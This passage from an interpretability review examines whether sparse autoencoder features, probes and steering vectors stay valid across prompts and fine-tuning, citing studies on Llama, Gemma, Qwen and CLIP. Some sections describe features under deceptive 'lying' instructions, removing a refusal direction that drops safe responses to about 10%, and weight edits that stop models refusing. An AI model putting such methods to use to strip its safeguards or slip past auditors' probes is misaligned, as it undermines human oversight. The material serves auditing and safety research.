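Suppose a latent fires on true statements under honest prompts and on false statements under lying prompts. If it is the only active latent in our comparison, the overlap is 100% between a true statement under the honest prompt and a false one under the lying prompt, but zero when the same true statement appears under both prompts. We can't determine from either number whether the latent represents truth under one prompt and the model's upcoming answer under the other, or the upcoming answer under both. Lampinen and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that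 SAE latents keep a constant meaning throughout a conversation.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The truthful and neutral prompts produced similar patterns, while the deceptive one caused much larger changes, especially around layers 10 to 15 of Llama. But the researchers averaged each latent's activation over the whole dataset before comparing prompts. If half the statements are true, a latent that switches from activating on true statements to activating on false ones can keep the same average, so this method would miss that reversal.

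To test whether a latent keeps its meaning across prompts, we can keep the dictionary fixed and check the latent against something outside it. For a latent that seems to represent truth, we would take statements whose truth we know and measure whether the latent fires on the true ones in each prompt, and whether removing it has the same effect on the model's answers. If it passes only one of these checks, we would have to say whether "the same feature" means the same response or the same effect. Training a separate SAE on each prompt's text would be a worse test, because it would bring back the differences between training runs, and the topic of the text can also affect the comparison.

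## Whether features survive fine-tuning

Unlike a change of prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so even identical text can produce different activations. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers who have one for a base model want to reuse it on the chat model fine-tuned from that base. Some report that old SAEs and probes still work after fine-tuning, while others find that the old latents no longer fit the new model's activations.

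Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, argued early on that SAEs can be reused after fine-tuning. They trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models and tested each SAE on the other version. In Mistral-7B, the base SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, and the chat model's own SAE preserved 99.01%. A score of 0% corresponds to setting the activations to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The base SAE raised the loss by only about 0.10 and the chat SAE by about 0.09, though Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing is an unrealistic baseline.

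The swap failed on fewer than 1% of activations, which were unusually long vectors. It also failed on all of Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. Training the Mistral base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed the failure on long vectors, whereas training a chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million. Researchers have since reused SAEs on larger models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to post-trained versions.

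### Three ways a feature can change

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a framework for separating the possible changes. They study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. As before, an activation a(x) is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its strength. They write fᵢ(x) for the strength of feature i on input x, and φᵢ for the vector that encodes it. Later layers recover the feature with a reader rᵢ, for which rᵢ·a(x) ≈ fᵢ(x). Fine-tuning can change each part:

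- **The encoding moves.** φᵢ rotates, shrinks or grows.
- **The feature fires on different inputs.** fᵢ(x) changes, although φᵢ may stay the same.
- **Later layers stop reading the feature.** The model's rᵢ no longer matches φᵢ.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we measure the first feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with a reader, (1, 0). If the features have strengths 2 and 1, the activation is (2, 1) and the reader correctly gives 2. Fine-tuning then rotates the directions to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The same strengths now produce the activation (0.4, 2.2), and the old reader gives 0.4. A new reader, (0.6, 0.8), still gives 2, so the feature is intact, but anyone using the old reader would think it had lost most of its strength.

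The model's later layers and an auditor's probe both read features, and either can fail without the other. If fine-tuning rotates a feature's direction, it can also adjust the later layers to match, but a frozen probe will still read the old direction.

Masip and colleagues distinguish this mismatch from a loss of capacity, which they define as

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)².

Capacity is 1 when φᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature, as in the example before and after the rotation. It falls when features overlap, or when an overlapping feature fades relative to the others. Later layers can sometimes still read a feature exactly after its capacity falls. If only the first feature moves to (0.6, 0.8), its capacity falls to 0.61, but the reader (1.67, 0) still recovers its strength exactly. Masip and colleagues' claim that later layers can't recover lost capacity is therefore too strong. Overlap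 does lasting damage when there are more features than dimensions, or when such a reader amplifies substantial noise.

One theory predicts that features inactive on the new data will not change, unless the optimiser shrinks unused weights. Features that are active in both tasks but play conflicting roles should change most.

They tried the framework on a vision transformer that learned five pairs of image classes in turn, using a crosscoder to follow its features. To correct for any mismatch, they built new classifiers from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy only on the first task, so they concluded that fading explained most of the forgetting. But a weighted sum of decoder directions isn't necessarily the best classifier, and a newly fitted one might have recovered more accuracy.

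### Counting the features that persist

*Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (Horn and Elliott, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether features survive fine-tuning. Horn and Elliott trained a one-layer transformer on English and Python, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua (another programming language) and a second copy on simple stories. Each model had its own SAE with 16,384 latents. They counted a feature as persisting if its firing correlated above 80% with that of some latent in the fine-tuned model, and as disappearing otherwise. They counted unmatched latents in the fine-tuned model as emerging.

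Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6% of the dictionary, persisted in either fine-tuned copy, including one that fired on variable assignments. A feature for Python's "except" clauses disappeared in the Lua model, where the closest latent had a 41% correlation with it. That latent still responded to "except" but was far more active on other tokens.

The original feature may have started to fire on more inputs, or the new dictionary may have caused the change. With a fixed threshold, both cases count as a disappearance.

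### Similar activations, different latents

Using the same frozen SAE before and after fine-tuning avoids the noise that retraining the SAE would add. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning a separate copy on each of four tasks. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models on the same tokens, for both the raw activations and the SAE's 262,144 latents.

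| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns can be right. Suppose an activation changes from (100, 1.1, 0.9) to (100, 0.9, 1.1), so that no entry moves by more than 0.2. The SAE's constant vector supplies the 100, and each of two latents equals one of the other entries, or zero if that entry is below 1. The latents therefore change from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1). The cosine between the activations is 0.999996, but the cosine between the latents is 0, because the active latent has switched off and the inactive one has switched on.

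The few very large entries in real activations can dominate a raw cosine in the same way, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Even at a cosine of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the whole vector. In Gemma's 1,152 dimensions, this would typically change the projection onto a random direction by about 0.8% of the activation's length. That is enough to switch any latent close to its threshold on or off, and if only one latent in 2,000 were that close, about 130 would switch.

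Raw cosine similarity can therefore miss important changes. Chopra also moved the original activations by one standard deviation along the main directions of change and counted the latents that switched on or off. This identifies the latents most sensitive to fine-tuning, but counting switched latents can exaggerate unimportant changes, and it doesn't show whether the model uses those latents differently.

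Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*). They trained an SAE on the original image encoder and applied it to three fine-tuned versions. Overall similarity here is a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

| Version | Overall similarity to the original | Unexplained variance | Original latents kept |
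|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Penalty for changing activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |

After standard fine-tuning, the SAE reconstructed activations less accurately than predicting their mean would have, so the 19% is weak evidence about which features survived. But rotation alone can't explain the poor reconstruction, because it would have left the similarity score at 1.00.

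The last row is closer to the language-model results. The SAE reconstructed these activations almost as well as it did the originals, yet a third of the latents changed.

### Old features on new inputs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. They tested base SAEs on the chat versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Reconstruction was only 7% to 8% worse on chat models reading chat text than on base models reading ordinary text, and most of that difference came from the change of text.

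They then selected tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of the total. On each of these tokens, the base and chat activations had 100 active latents each and shared between about 18 and 67 of them (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either, was 0.1 to 0.5). This fits the idea that old features fire on new inputs. However, a rotated feature could also activate a different latent, and the selected tokens were the ones on which the activations differed most.

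Their study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative because it includes an intervention. In the base model and again in the chat model, they looked for latents of the base SAE that fired more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 were the same in both models. They then combined each set's decoder directions to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the combination found in the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Removing the one found in the base model cut it only to about 70%.

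The chat model can therefore refuse using directions that were already in the base dictionary. But Galichin and colleagues fitted each combination of latents to the known refusal direction, and the better combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, so it would probably have had some effect regardless of what its individual latents represented. The prompts also differed in format, because the base model has no chat template.

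Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* that a latent usually keeps its concept through fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly destroyed the model's mathematical ability, while zeroing random ones did not.

They also tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. They put solved problems in the original model's prompt and recorded which latents changed. Of the top 100, 57 matched latents that fine-tuning changed. They then measured how strongly the predicted latents responded to other subjects. In three models, these scores correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance. Because the scores use only the original model, the correlations don't test whether the latents kept their concepts after fine-tuning.

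### Probes and steering vectors

Probing is easier than training an SAE because a probe only has to separate two groups. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning each base model on a stronger model's output. The prompts paired harmful requests with harmless ones that used the same alarming words. Scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

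| Base model | Rotation of the harmfulness direction | Old probe, base model | Old probe, reasoning model | New probe, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

Each version has a difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts, and the rotation θ is the angle between these two differences. If the rotation were the only problem and activations were spread equally in all directions, by the same amount in both groups, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the available separation, or 82% to 86%. It kept 88% to 98%. A probe only measures movement along its weight vector, so part of the rotation may have been in directions it ignores. The results were similar for the developers'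 instruction-tuned models.

The probe's cut-off transferred less well than its ranking. On a second set of prompts, the old probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. An auditor who reuses a probe should therefore recalibrate it. As a related precaution, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tests its probes on held-out data from the original models, where they scored 0.947 and 0.966, before tracking how the frozen probes' scores drift in fine-tuned versions.

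Steering vectors also transfer, but less completely. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improve mathematical performance kept 28% to 74% of their benefit when researchers moved them from instruction-tuned or math-specialized models to the related base models. Vectors are usually reused in the other direction, from a base model to its fine-tuned version, and they might transfer better one way than the other.

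In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models to build in steering that stopped them refusing requests. Further supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the effect on average, while training with human feedback removed 2%. Yet fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit. The models presumably learned another way to refuse, so an intervention can lose its effect even when it remains in the weights.

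### When the answer doesn't use the feature

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) looked for features that a model still represents but doesn't use in its answers. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock measured performance by d′, the distance between the two groups' scores in standard deviations. Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages and 2.66 on newspaper articles, but the d′ of the models' answers was often near zero or negative. A negative d′ means that the models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average.

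Probes fitted before fine-tuning still worked at the positions of the text itself. They worked only partly at the position where the model answers, although newly fitted probes could still separate the groups there. This suggests that the encoding there had moved.

However, simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the models may never have had a single feature for AI authorship that could have influenced their answers.

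Laubrock's second task avoids this difficulty. Probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this information. Post-training corrected the answers. Fine-tuning can therefore connect an existing feature to the output as well as disconnect it.

To locate the changes, Laubrock swapped activations between versions of the same model. In the authorship task, from the middle layers onward, swapping activations at positions after the text, but not within it, transferred the change in the answers. However, the altered weights were mostly in early layers, so examining only the last layers would have missed the source.

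### Features that move between layers

A feature can also seem to vanish because researchers look for it only at its original layer. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features across 12 layers and 300 epochs (passes through the training images) of a small vision transformer. To look for each latent at every other layer and epoch, they applied the original SAE there, and they also trained a new SAE and found its best-matching latent. They kept the higher of the two correlations.

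A feature counted as having migrated if the average position of its matches moved by more than one layer. Migration happened mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers. Where it was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At most 4% of the features from any starting point moved to deeper layers. Features in deep layers settled sooner.

Choosing the best of 960 latents, and then the better of two scores, makes chance matches more likely. Järve and colleagues also trained this model from scratch, so it isn't known how often fine-tuning causes migration. In the vision transformer that Masip and colleagues trained on successive tasks, features in the last layer lost capacity while those in earlier layers gained it, so it's worth checking several layers before declaring a feature lost.

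### Testing old and new tools together

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test the old tool, a refitted tool and an intervention on the same checkpoints. For a feature such as "French", they would test whether each tool detects French in unseen text, and whether adding each tool's direction for French still makes the model write French.

| What happened | Old reader works | New reader works | Adding the old direction works | Adding the new direction works |
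|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing important changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The encoding moved | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The feature now fires on other inputs | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Later layers stopped reading it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The feature left this layer | No | No | No | No |

Real results would be a matter of degree. A partial rotation, for example, might leave the old reader working but weaken the old direction's effect. Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Tsatsos compared old and new probes but did not intervene, while Galichin and colleagues intervened using only directions built from the old dictionary.

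Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base also requires a second run of the same fine-tuning, to measure how much the result varies between runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen SAE to find the 10,000 pairs of latents that fired together most strongly at two layers of Qwen3-1.7B. On a scale from 0 (the same pairs) to 1 (no pairs in common), supervised fine-tuning moved the model about 0.06 from its base, but two runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. After the same number of steps of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, the model was 0.032 to 0.036 from its base, and the runs were 0.030 to 0.033 apart. Much of the apparent effect of preference training could therefore be variation between runs.

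Even the clear shift under supervised fine-tuning wasn't proof of a new mechanism. The latents involved affected the model's output, but Chen and colleagues could not show that this effect was specific to the fine-tuned model.
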